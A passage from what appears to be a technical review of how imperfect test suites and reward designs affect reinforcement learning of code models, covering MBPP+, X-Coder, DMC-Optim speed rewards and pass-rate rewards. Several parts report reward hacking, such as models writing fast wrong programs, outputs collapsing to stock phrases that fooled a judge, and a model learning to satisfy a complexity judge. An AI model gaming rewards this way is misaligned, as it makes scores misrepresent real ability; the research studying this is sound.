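Gaps in ordinary test suites are also systematic, since a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang studied this case using MBPP, which has about three tests per problem, and MBPP+, an extended version that adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. One group of models received rewards from the original tests, and the other from the added tests alone. Both groups used the same models, problems, random seeds and number of training steps.

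The additional tests, which Zhang calls "hardened", replace the originals and are not a stricter version of them. On 313 of the 378 problems, the two sets share no tests. Across all the runs with the additional tests, 1.4% of the rewarded attempts would have failed the originals. The experiment is therefore not nested like the threshold sweep, in which any attempt that passes a stricter threshold also passes a looser one.

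Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, for 400 steps with five seeds for each set of tests, then repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. All the models trained on 250 problems and were evaluated on 128 other MBPP problems and 164 from HumanEval+, another collection of basic exercises.

The experiment was preregistered, meaning that Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data. The criteria covered four questions:

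- Does training on the original tests cost less than 1.5 points on new problems?
- Does the share of false positives among rewarded attempts stay flat or fall during training?
- Can a cheap check before training predict which problems will produce them?
- Are they much more common on the problems that this check flags?

For the main model, the answer to all four questions was yes. The models trained on the additional tests scored 0.20 points higher on new problems, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The share of false positives rose from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, a change well within the noise.

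For the check, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. The rank correlation between this share and the share of false positives during training was 0.80, where 1 would mean both ranked the problems identically. On the 77 flagged problems, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

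The other two models gave similar results. The correlations were 0.81 for deepseek-coder and 0.70 for Llama. Flagged problems differed from other problems by 45.6 points for deepseek-coder and 34.4 for Llama, compared with 43.8 for Qwen. The average loss on new problems also stayed within the margin, although Llama's results on MBPP alone were too uncertain to rule out a larger loss. The share of false positives fell slightly during training for deepseek-coder.

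### Are the false positives really wrong?

A program that passes three tests and fails one of a hundred others usually has a bug, but the extra tests can also be wrong. Zhang first planned to check this by hand on small samples, but the plan failed twice. In the first sample of 24, eight verdicts depended on flaws in the tests, and in the second, Zhang had to overturn the verdicts on six of 20 programs marked wrong. Zhang then classified all 2,821 false positives from the main model using written rules for each problem.

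Only 47.6% of the programs that failed were actually wrong. The others failed because an additional test rejected correct code, used an input that the problem does not allow, expected a different convention or hit a resource limit. The share was 68.8% under the first version of the rules and fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests. It was 45.4% for deepseek-coder and 62.8% for Llama, though Zhang checked Llama's programs least thoroughly.

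Both verifiers in the comparison were imperfect, because the original tests reward some wrong programs and the additional tests reject some correct ones. The evaluation also used the additional tests for scoring, which should have favoured the models trained on them, but those models still gained almost nothing.

Wrong rewards were still fairly common. In about 12% of the main model's groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so training reinforced only programs that failed the additional tests. As a result, training rewards were 8.4 points higher with the original tests than with the additional ones, with no matching difference in ability on new problems, so judging a model by its training reward would overestimate its ability.

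### Why the gaps did so little damage

Training in this experiment lasted only 400 steps and improved the main model by just 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+. A margin of 1.5 points is more than half of any of these gains. The result rules out a large loss, but training produced little improvement for wrong rewards to reduce.

The models in the threshold sweep also differed little by step 400. Zhang ran a preregistered continuation of 800 steps with deepseek-coder and Llama, using three seeds per set of tests. The share of groups in which all the accepted programs were false positives did not grow in either model. This null result is fairly firm for deepseek-coder but weaker for Llama, where the test would have missed a rise of about four percentage points nearly two-thirds of the time.

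The nature of the errors probably also matters. On the problem that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different. Samples from the untrained models already contained the typical wrong outputs, and on nine of 11 such problems these outputs were at least as common among false positives before training as after. Zhang concludes that the tests select mistakes the model already makes and do not teach it new ones.

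A slow algorithm is a different sort of mistake because the same habit earns reward on many problems. A model that learns to write the direct simulation for one contest problem can do the same for many others, while a missed edge case in one MBPP exercise gives it nothing to reuse in the next. This difference would explain why a persistent error had no general effect, but Zhang's experiment did not test it.

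There is some evidence that wrong rewards hurt performance on certain problems. On the 47 new MBPP problems that the check flagged, the main model scored 1.6 points higher after training on the additional tests, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.8. On the other 81, the difference was close to zero. But Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, five problems account for 60% of the difference, and deepseek-coder showed the reverse, with a loss of 1.4 points.

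Equal scores can also hide different failures, as they did in the threshold sweep. Zhang compared pass rates, not the reasons why programs failed.

### Wrong expected outputs in contest training

*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the sweep because it uses contest-style programming problems. Language models wrote all the training data, including the problems, solutions and tests. There were no human solutions to supply the expected outputs, so the team ran several generated solutions on each input and took the most common output as correct.

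On TACO problems, which have known answers, the vote of eight solutions was right 94.7% of the time, so about 5.3% of the expected outputs were wrong. A human audit of 150 of the generated problems, done before a final round of filtering, found a higher error rate of 12.7%. The team kept its more strongly verified data for reinforcement learning, so the error rate there may well have been lower.

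These errors are also systematic. A vote goes wrong when several solutions make the same mistake, and the resulting test then rejects correct programs and accepts programs that repeat the mistake. Models often misread a problem in similar ways, so the model in training may be quite likely to make the same mistake.

Training still helped. On LiveCodeBench version 5, reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 60.3% to 62.9% and the 14-billion-parameter model from 64.2% to 67.5%. For the smaller model, Wu and colleagues also counted the types of failure in each evaluation run:

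| Failure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 69.6 | 67.9 |
| Time limit exceeded | 13.7 | 11.5 |
| Ran out of tokens | 21.9 | 11.8 |
| Syntax error | 0.0 | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement came from more responses finishing within the token limit. Timeouts and wrong answers both fell slightly, by less than the variation between runs. The experiment shows that training can work despite wrong expected outputs, but it had no comparison run with correct ones, so it doesn't show how much the errors reduced the improvement.

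Wu and colleagues used a pass-rate reward, which probably helped here. With 20 tests, one wrong label lowers a correct program's reward for passing tests by a twentieth, whereas a binary reward would give that program nothing. If 5.3% of labels were wrong independently of one another, only about a third of problems with 20 tests would have no wrong labels. In practice, wrong labels probably cluster on confusing problems, which would leave more problems without any.

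### What holds across studies

Other experiments also support the broad conclusion that random errors mostly slow learning. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5 7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. But in the same study, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though the factor $1-a-b$ is still 0.4 at that rate. How well a model tolerates errors evidently depends on the model and the training setup as well as the error rate. Training length also matters, because a model that learns more slowly ends up worse if training stops at a fixed point.

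Systematic errors have much more varied effects. Gupta and Joshi single out exploitable false positives, in which the verifier wrongly accepts something the model can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier that wrongly accepted any answer containing "python" reduced the solve rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the verifier instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", the rate levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger word that was accepted only half the time had no such effect, because its advantage over genuine attempts to solve the problem was too small. In another study, the judge was a language model that wrongly accepted certain stock openings, and eventually 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

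By this definition, slow programs are exploitable, since a model can write them easily and a relaxed verifier accepts them reliably. Yet the relaxed models in the threshold sweep neither collapsed nor fell behind in pass@1, probably because a slow program still has to solve the problem. The word "python" earns the reward without any arithmetic, but a brute-force program has to give the right answers on every small test, and on easier problems it may be fast enough for the large ones too. Gupta and Joshi do not discuss the sweep, and their three main outcomes (slower learning, collapse and gradual loss of accuracy) do not include a case where the type of failure changes while the score stays constant.

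The review's 58 studies also cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Qwen is an awkward choice for studying wrong rewards because Qwen2.5-Math improved by 21.4 points on one mathematics benchmark when trained with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the benchmark's questions were in the model's training data.

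None of these studies compares random and systematic errors on contest problems at the same false positive rate. Existing materials would allow such a test, with one model trained under the relaxed reward $R_2$ and another under a verifier that accepts bad programs at random, as often as $R_2$ accepts slow ones. If the derivation is right, the second model should learn more slowly but without a bias toward slow programs.

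## Adding harder tests without rejecting correct programs

Larger tests can catch slow programs that small tests let through, but a generated test may break the problem's rules or be so heavy that correct programs run out of time. Adding such a test replaces false positives with false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, in which Chambon, Zheng and colleagues trained CWM to write faster programs, addresses this by limiting how many known correct solutions the new tests may reject.

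### How the new tests are made

The team started with the original CodeContests, which has 12,275 problems with human solutions labelled correct or incorrect. They kept problems with Python solutions of both kinds and reran those solutions on the original tests, which left 3,928 problems. They could then use the solutions to check whether a new test rejected incorrect programs without also rejecting correct ones.

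As in CodeContests+ and HardTests, a language model (here CWM) writes programs that generate inputs. Its prompt includes the problem statement and one correct human solution. The rest works as follows:

1. The model writes ten generators for each problem.
2. The team runs each generator 15 times. For correctness tests, it produces five edge cases, five small inputs and five typical ones. For speed tests, which the paper calls optimization tests, large inputs replace the small ones.
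3. Up to ten correct human solutions run on the 15 inputs. Unless at least two of them agree on all 15 outputs, the team discards the whole batch.
4. The agreed outputs become the expected outputs, and one of the agreeing solutions runs again as a final check.

The team kept about three-quarters of the batches, which gave 430,215 correctness tests and 352,740 speed tests. But agreement between two solutions out of ten is a weak requirement, because the other eight might all fail, so the team applied a second set of rules.

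### The limits on rejecting correct solutions

| Rule | Correctness tests | Speed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a test if more than this share of correct solutions time out | 20% | 90% |
| Remove a test if more than this share crash or give a wrong answer | 40% | 40% |
| Most new tests that the timeout rule may remove | 25% | 25% |
| Most remaining new tests that the crash rule may remove | 30% | 30% |
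| Drop the problem if it loses more than this share of its correct solutions | 25% | 25% |
| Drop the problem if fewer correct solutions than this remain | 5 | 1 |
| Drop the problem if more than this share of incorrect solutions still pass | 5% | no limit |

Suppose a problem has 40 correct solutions and 100 new correctness tests, and on each of 30 tests, more than a fifth of the solutions time out. Under the timeout rule, the team can remove only the worst 25 tests, so the other five stay. If nine of the 40 solutions (22.5%) then fail at least one remaining test, the team keeps the problem but no longer labels those nine "correct". If 11 solutions (27.5%) fail, the team drops the problem.

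The two columns differ most on timeouts. When many correct solutions time out on a correctness test, the input is probably too heavy for a pass-or-fail check. On a speed test, the same timeouts help separate fast solutions from slow ones, so the team does not count them as errors. A speed test is useless only if nearly every correct solution times out.

The 25% limit is a compromise, because a solution labelled correct may fail a new test due to a bug in the solution or a fault in the test, and the rules don't distinguish the two cases. After relabelling, every solution still labelled correct passes every remaining correctness test by construction, so the false negative rate cannot be measured from the finished dataset.

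The filters are necessary, though, because the unfiltered correctness tests reject some correct solutions. On a sample of 257 problems, these tests cut the average share of incorrect solutions that pass from 8.3% to 2.1%, but they also cut the share of correct solutions that pass from nearly 100% to 90.0%. On 34 problems, that share fell by more than 25 percentage points. Filtering removed 867 of the 3,928 problems.

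### When a rejection is justified

The team examined some problems by hand, and the table shows six of them before any filtering. Every solution labelled correct for these six had passed the original tests.

| Problem | Incorrect solutions that pass, before and after | Correct solutions that still pass | The team's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| train/103 | 32.9%, 0% | 98.3% | The tests expose real bugs |
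| train/77 | 20.3%, 3.0% | 80.5% | A hard problem that the old tests covered badly |
| train/20 | 0%, 0% | 92.7% | Some "correct" solutions have real bugs |
| train/97 | 27.6%, 0% | 48.0% | A generated input breaks the problem's rules |
| train/67 | 5.3%, 0% | 11.8% | The inputs are too slow for most correct solutions |
| train/88 | 2.0%, 0% | 18.2% | The tests stay too harsh even after filtering |

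On train/67, the new tests caught a single incorrect solution but rejected 15 of 17 correct ones. A model trained on that suite would rarely earn a reward for solving the problem. Yet all six suites would look excellent if judged only on incorrect solutions.

The problem closest to being dropped is train/77, where the tests reject 30 of the 154 solutions labelled correct. It stays because the loss is below 25%, and Chambon and colleagues argue that dropping such problems would leave mostly easy ones. Their inspection suggests that the tests catch real subtleties, but they do not report a verdict on each of the 30 solutions. If half of the 30 were correct, the verifier would reject about a tenth of the correct programs for this problem.

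The rules also remove many problems that have several valid answers. The pipeline compares outputs directly, so correct solutions to these problems look like failures when their outputs differ. CodeContests+ keeps such problems by adding checkers.

### Measuring speed against human programs

Valid large tests make it possible to reward speed, but runtimes are noisy. Correct human solutions take an average of 0.088 seconds on the original tests, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second can change which program looks faster. The average rises to 0.334 seconds on the speed tests.

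The team also required runtimes to vary within a problem. For each test they averaged the runtimes of the correct human solutions, then divided the spread of the middle half of these averages by their median:

$$\text{spread} = \frac{\text{75th percentile} - \text{25th percentile}}{\text{median}} \ge 0.3.$$

If the median test takes 0.10 seconds and the middle half ranges from 0.08 to 0.15 seconds, the spread divided by the median is 0.7, and the problem qualifies. In an interim set of 2,423 problems, 48.2% qualified with the speed tests, compared with at most 3.8% with any category of original tests. The final dataset, DMC-Optim, has 1,302 qualifying problems, with 1,000 for training and 302 for evaluation.

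The most successful reward ranks a program against human solutions on every speed test. Let $p_t(y)$ be the position of program $y$ on test $t$, from 0 for the fastest to 1 for the slowest. The program's score is the average over all $T$ speed tests:

$$a(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y).$$

In the strictest version, a program passes only if it is correct and its average position across the tests is at most 0.30. For example, a correct program with positions of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.25 on three tests averages 0.25, so it passes even though it exceeds 0.30 on one test.

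This works only with careful timing. When the team timed programs on the machines that ran the training, the average position of unchanged code varied by 41 percentage points between the best and worst run. They moved the timing to separate machines, where scores shifted by about 3 points between repeated measurements.

The choice of problems also matters. After 5,000 steps with the ranking reward, 16.1% of attempts were both correct and among the fastest 30%, compared with 9.1% when the team trained on problems without enough spread.

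### What training on these tests achieved

The next table compares three kinds of training after 10,000 steps. "Original tests" and "filtered tests" reward correctness under ordinary time limits, and "filtered tests" adds both sets of new tests. "Ranking" also requires a program to be among the fastest 30%. The first two result columns are for the 302 DMC-Optim problems.

| Model | Training | Correct | Correct and in the fastest half | LiveCodeBench pass@1 |
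|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 44.2% |
| | Filtered tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 42.1% |
| | Ranking | 46.2% | 31.3% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Original tests | 54.8% | 21.1% | 52.7% |
| | Filtered tests | 60.0% | 28.7% | 51.9% |
| | Ranking | 55.7% | 39.6% | 49.1% |
| CWM 32B | Original tests | 69.8% | 30.7% | 56.4% |
| | Filtered tests | 71.5% | 35.6% | 55.2% |
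| | Ranking | 70.2% | 50.4% | 53.9% |

On DMC-Optim, the filtered tests raised the share of correct programs for all three models. But the same pipeline produced the evaluation tests, so any correct programs that the new tests wrongly reject count as wrong there too. On LiveCodeBench, all three models did slightly worse, whereas every overall score rose in the earlier comparisons of CodeContests+, HardTests and Themis with older suites. This may be because this LiveCodeBench evaluation was so lenient about time that it gave almost no credit for faster programs, or because the new tests penalise some correct programs, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

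The ranking reward had a much larger effect on speed. Chambon and colleagues report that it also preserves correctness, which is true compared with the original tests. But compared with the filtered tests alone, Qwen 2.5 32B lost 4.3 points. The team gives no margin of error for that model, though for the 7B model a difference of about 2 points between single runs would be significant.

The losses on LiveCodeBench were concentrated in its hard problems. CWM solved 29.8% of them after training on the original tests, 26.9% with the filtered tests and 25.8% with the ranking reward. All ten alternatives the team tried on CWM did worse on hard problems than training on the original tests. But all ten were compared with the same baseline, so if it scored high by chance, they would all look worse than they are. With ten attempts per problem, a model trained with the ranking reward to reach the fastest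 half matched the baseline at 44.7%, so it could still solve as many hard problems, but less reliably.

This resembles the trade-off in the threshold sweep, but the team does not break the failures down by type, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

### The time limit as a second setting

A test rejects a slow program only if its input is large enough to make the program exceed the time limit. At 250 million comparisons per second, the slow scan for the distinct-values problem can process about 16,000 different numbers in half a second, 32,000 in 2 seconds and 71,000 in 10 seconds. If the largest test has 20,000 numbers, the slow scan passes under a 2-second limit and fails under a half-second one. Shortening the limit therefore has much the same effect as raising the coverage threshold. For a quadratic program, a limit 20 times as long allows a list only about 4.5 times as long, so changing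 the limit has a less than proportional effect.

Some verifiers need long time limits because their machines are slow or busy. Suppose a verifier allows three times the runtime of a reference solution, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. If the reference takes 5 seconds, the limit is 15 seconds, so a program can be three times slower and pass. If the reference takes 0.1 seconds, the 10-second minimum applies, and a program 100 times slower still passes. The original CodeContests tests are similarly short. A program 100 times slower than the average correct solution would need 8.8 seconds, which is within the 10-second maximum on the team's timing machines.

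The team trained the 7B model with several limits on the speed tests:

| Limit per speed test | Correct | Correct and in the fastest half | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| 2 seconds | 46.6% | 22.1% | 10.6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% |

The half-second limit achieved nearly as much as the ranking reward, with no loss of correctness on these problems. It needs no human runtimes during training, so it is much simpler to use.

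But tighter time limits can fail badly. In another version, each test had its own limit, taken from the distribution of human runtimes on that test. After 5,000 steps, 31.0% to 35.5% of the programs were correct, compared with 40.9% for a ranking reward. Too many groups contained no success, and the team stopped these runs early. With a ranking reward, a good position on one test can make up for a bad one on another.

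The limit also affects how models compare in an evaluation. The team scored the same LiveCodeBench programs from the 7B models under different limits:

| Limit per test | Trained on original tests | Trained with ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 44.2% | 40.6% | 3.6 |
| 2 seconds | 42.0% | 40.2% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 seconds | 37.2% | 36.6% | 0.6 |
| 0.1 seconds | 30.6% | 29.6% | 1.0 |

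Half of the apparent loss disappears when the time limit is 2 seconds, which is common in contests. The ranking model still never overtakes the other one, probably because most LiveCodeBench tests are too small for its speed to matter.

### Speed credit only for correct programs

The ranking reward above uses a single verdict for correctness and speed, so a correct program that is too slow earns the same −1 as a wrong one. Other rewards combine the two differently, and some of them have flaws.

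The simplest approach is to add a speed score to a correctness score. A program that prints n for the distinct-values problem is wrong but extremely fast, so it earns part of the reward. If all 16 attempts in a group are wrong, the fast ones get a positive advantage, and the model learns to write fast, wrong programs. With this reward, the share of correct programs from the 7B model fell to 35.8%, compared with 46.2% for the single verdict. The difference was much smaller for CWM, which scored 68.3% compared with 70.2%. When the team rewarded speed alone, the 7B model stopped producing correct programs.

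A two-step reward avoids this by giving wrong programs −1 and correct ones between 0 and 1, depending on speed. The table shows this reward for the earlier group of attempts at the distinct-values problem, where correct programs get 0 if they are slow and 1 if they are fast.

| Program | Number | Advantage, single verdict | Advantage, two-step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fast | 4 | +1.5 | +1.125 |
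| Correct but slow | 6 | −0.5 | +0.125 |
| Wrong | 6 | −0.5 | −0.875 |

The two-step reward still favours fast programs, but it no longer scores slow programs the same as wrong ones. If the trade-off in the threshold sweep arises because a strict reward scores them the same, the two-step reward should protect correctness, though the programs will probably be somewhat slower.

The results for Qwen 2.5 32B fit that prediction. When a two-step reward that graded speed coarsely replaced the single verdict, the share of its programs that were correct rose from 55.7% to 59.6%, and its LiveCodeBench score rose from 49.1% to 52.4%. The share that were both correct and in the fastest half fell from 39.6% to 36.3%. For the other two models, the share of correct programs hardly changed and the loss of speed was larger. Chambon and colleagues prefer the single verdict because it did best on speed overall,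 but where correctness matters more, the two-step reward looks at least as good.

### Rewarding time complexity instead of runtime

*Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a small general-purpose model whose training also rewards efficiency only after correctness. Reinforcement learning for code had two stages. In the first, the reward for correctness was the fraction of tests passed. The second added a bonus for programs that passed all of them:

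$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correctness}} & \text{if any test fails,} \\ R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correctness}} + R_{\text{time}} & \text{if every test passes.} \end{cases}$$

The bonus depends on a language model trained as a judge, which estimates a program's time complexity from its code and compares it with the best known complexity for the problem. Because the judge does not use measured running time, it can identify a quadratic program even when all the tests are small, and a busy machine does not affect the result. But its estimates can be wrong, and Yang and colleagues do not report how often they are. The reference complexities also come from language models.

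The finished model scored 76.9% on LiveCodeBench version 6, up from 65.6% before the two code stages. It also solved 17 of 20 problems from five recent LeetCode contests, where the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 13. These are strong results for a 3-billion-parameter model, but they do not show what the time bonus contributed, because the LiveCodeBench gain covers both code stages and a short final stage of training on tool use, and no control run continued without the bonus. The second stage also selected problems differently, so a fair control would need to use the same problems and number of steps.

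During the second stage, the time reward rose substantially and the correctness reward only modestly, which suggests that the model learned to satisfy the judge. The team published the model's programs for three LiveCodeBench problems from before and after this stage. In two of them, the new program replaced repeated binary searches with a single pass, which reduces the number of steps by a factor of about log n. With 200,000 numbers, the old programs would already have needed only a few million steps, so the change would rarely affect a contest verdict.

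The third case is more important. The task is to find the lowest total cost of sorting a list by swapping neighbours, where the cost of each swap depends on its position. The old program carried out every swap, almost 20 billion of them for a list of 200,000 numbers in reverse order. The new program calculates the cost of moving each number without performing the swaps, and the number of steps grows in proportion to n log n for a list of n numbers.

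Rewards based on runtime seem to favour smaller savings. Chambon and colleagues asked a language model to explain the speed differences between programs written by CWM trained with a ranking reward and by CWM trained on the original tests. In 47% of the 174 pairs that the language model could classify, the ranking-trained model's program was faster because it read and printed data faster. In another 34% the gain came from minor savings such as tighter loops, and in only 13% from a better complexity class.

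## Partial credit instead of all-or-nothing rewards

Each reward in the threshold sweep uses a single cutoff between success and failure, and partial credit seems to avoid the need to choose one. Under a pass-rate reward, a correct but slow program can earn more than one that fails the small tests and less than a correct, fast one. Partial credit also lets the model learn from groups in which no attempt fully succeeds, because the attempts' pass rates usually differ, whereas a binary reward gives them all the same score.

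But the pass rate depends on how many tests of each size the suite contains. In the earlier group of attempts at the distinct-values problem, four programs sort, six use the slow scan and six give wrong answers. Suppose the suite has 20 tests, the slow scan passes all the small ones and none of the large ones, and the wrong programs pass 30% of the tests whatever the mix of sizes.

| Program | Number | Reward, 16 small and 4 large tests | Advantage | Reward, 4 small and 16 large tests | Advantage |
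|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fast | 4 | 1 | +0.34 | 1 | +0.56 |
| Right answers, too slow | 6 | 0.8 | +0.14 | 0.2 | −0.24 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 0.3 | −0.36 | 0.3 | −0.14 |

The update makes slow programs more likely when most tests are small, but when most are large, it reduces their probability more than that of wrong programs. Whoever assembles the test suite therefore sets the verifier's strictness, perhaps without noticing.

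### Binary and pass-rate rewards compared

Several teams, including those behind X-Coder and Nanbeige, train with pass rates, but a controlled comparison with the binary reward requires separate runs that differ only in the reward. Li and colleagues at Nanjing University published such a comparison in May 2026. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, which reason at length before they answer, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not. They used GRPO for all three models and also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the leave-one-out method (RLOO).

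The training set combined 880 LiveCodeBench problems with 2,641 from a collection of LeetCode problems, and the test set had 403 newer problems from the same two sources. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, or about 786,000 attempts in total.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
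| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Pass@1 hardly differs between the rewards except for Qwen3-4B, where the binary reward is 2.2 points ahead. On pass@16, the binary reward is ahead by 1.7 to 2.3 points (seven to nine problems) in all four comparisons.

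These scores have no margins of error. For the first model under GRPO, the team also listed which test problems each version solved at least once in 16 attempts. The binary version solved 15 that the pass-rate version missed, and missed 8 that the pass-rate version solved. Tossing a fair coin 23 times would give a split at least this uneven about one time in five. So there is good evidence that pass rates did not help, but weaker evidence that they did harm.

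Partial credit also did not let the model solve a new class of problems. The two versions had the same result on 3,424 of the 3,521 training problems, and each solved about half of the other 97.

Rewarding pass rates sped up the start of training. Under GRPO, the pass-rate version of the first model took a clear early lead but then lost it. Under RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation σ. Suppose four of sixteen attempts pass 15% of the tests and the other twelve pass 10%. Their advantages are +0.0375 and −0.0125 before dividing by σ, and +1.73 and −0.58 after, the same values as when four attempts solve the problem and twelve fail. GRPO therefore gives a five-point difference in pass rate as much weight as the difference between solving a problem and failing it.

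The team also tried two refinements on the first model:

- **Weighted tests.** Three models attempted each problem, and the team sorted its tests into easy, medium and hard by how often those attempts passed them. Harder tests then counted for more. This version reached 40.4% pass@1 and 55.3% pass@16.
- **Two stages.** The model trained on pass rates for 256 steps and on the binary reward for the other 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as with the binary reward throughout.

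The weighting imitates a reward Xiaomi used for its MiMo model. Xiaomi has not published the details, so the original may work better.

The comparison provides little evidence about slow programs. The team measured solve rates, not types of failure, and set time limits of at least 10 seconds, so even the binary reward allowed fairly slow programs to pass.

### Where the partial-credit updates point

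Li and colleagues ruled out the possibility that pass rates fail to help because most programs pass every test or none. Among groups whose rewards were not all equal, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the attempts in those groups had pass rates strictly between 0 and 1. Since the pass rates provided plenty of signal, the team examined its direction.

They took a checkpoint from early in a pass-rate run and looked for problems on which no attempt in the group passed every test. These are the groups where partial credit should matter most, since a binary reward ignores them. For each problem, they had the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 write a fully correct solution $y_{\text{full}}$, and dropped the problem if it could not. That left 392 problems. On each one, they applied a single small training step,

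$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

and measured how much more likely the correct solution had become:

$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{full}} \mid x).$$

For a small step size η, this change is approximately

$$\Delta \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{full}} \mid x)\big\rangle.$$

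The inner product is large when making attempt $y_i$ more likely also makes the correct solution more likely. So an update helps if the attempts with positive advantages are the ones that resemble the correct solution in this sense.

Δ was close to zero on most of the 392 problems. When the team added a reworded copy of the correct solution to the group and gave it a reward of 1, Δ became noticeably more positive with either kind of reward. They then repeated the step with one attempt at a time on 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, some attempts raised the probability of the correct solution and others lowered it, so their effects largely cancelled.

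The contrast with the added solution is partly built in, because a step towards a reworded copy of a program makes that program more likely. The probe also tracks only one correct solution per problem, and the model might have been moving towards a different one. On these groups, the binary reward gives a Δ of exactly zero. The probe can therefore explain why partial credit adds so little, but not why it scored lower on pass@16.

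### When a worse program scores higher

To find out why the attempts have conflicting effects, the team had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed attempt on the 392 problems with the correct solution. An attempt counted as helpful if it was close to that solution and a small fix might repair it. It counted as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on special cases that happened to fit the tests, or was too slow.

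On 318 problems, the group contained both harmful and helpful attempts. On 116 of these (36.5%), the best harmful attempt had a higher pass rate than every helpful one. On 225 of all 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful attempt had a positive advantage while at least one helpful attempt had a negative one. On such a problem, the update makes a program with the wrong approach more likely and a nearly correct one less likely.

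On 202 of the 318 problems, the best helpful attempt did at least as well as the best harmful one, so the pass rate is a noisy but still somewhat useful guide to progress.

The second figure depends heavily on how the judge works. DeepSeek-R1 saw each attempt's pass rate while judging it, and without this information the share of conflicting problems fell to 41.9%. With stricter instructions or GPT-5.4 as the judge, it fell as low as 21.5%. The share of problems on which a harmful attempt ranked first was much steadier, between 28.8% and 37.4% in all the variations. Both figures also rely on a questionable label, since an attempt that uses a different but valid algorithm and contains one small bug counts as harmful.

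One of the team's examples shows how a slow program earns a high score. Given a matrix of whole numbers, the program must print, for each cell, the remainder when the product of all the *other* cells is divided by 12345. A program can get the right answers by computing the full product of all the cells and dividing it by each cell in turn. But with 100,000 cells of nine digits each, that product has roughly 900,000 digits, and the program has to divide it 100,000 times.

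Keeping only the remainder keeps the numbers small, but division no longer works. If one cell contains 12345, the running product becomes 0, and the product of the other cells can't be recovered from it. A fast solution avoids division. For each cell, it multiplies the remainder of the product of all earlier cells by the remainder of the product of all later cells.

In the group Li and colleagues show, one attempt used division on the huge product, passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, and received a high advantage. Another attempt was closer to the fast solution but had a logical error. It passed fewer tests, so the update made it less likely, as a relaxed binary reward would also have done.

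### One sixth for each threshold

Zheng and colleagues tried partial credit within the threshold sweep itself. Their shaped reward gives a program one sixth for each of the six thresholds it clears, so a program that fails on an input of up to 100 characters gets 0 and one that passes everything gets 1. It equals the average of the six binary rewards:

$$R_{\text{shape}}(y) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k \in \{2,3,4,5,6,\infty\}} R_k(y).$$

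This follows because the thresholds are nested. The slow scan for the distinct-values problem passes the first four thresholds and fails the last two, so four of its binary rewards are 1 and two are 0. Their average is 4/6, the same total as giving one sixth of the credit for each threshold passed.

Unlike a pass rate, this reward does not depend on how many tests of each size the suite has. The slow scan gets 4/6 whether the suite has three large tests or 30. The spacing of the thresholds determines how much reward a program loses for being slow.

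In the group with four fast, six slow and six wrong programs, the shaped reward gives these advantages:

| Program | Number | $R_2$ to $R_5$ | $R_6$ and $R_\infty$ | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fast | 4 | +0.375 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| Right answers, too slow | 6 | +0.375 | −0.25 | +0.167 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | −0.625 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

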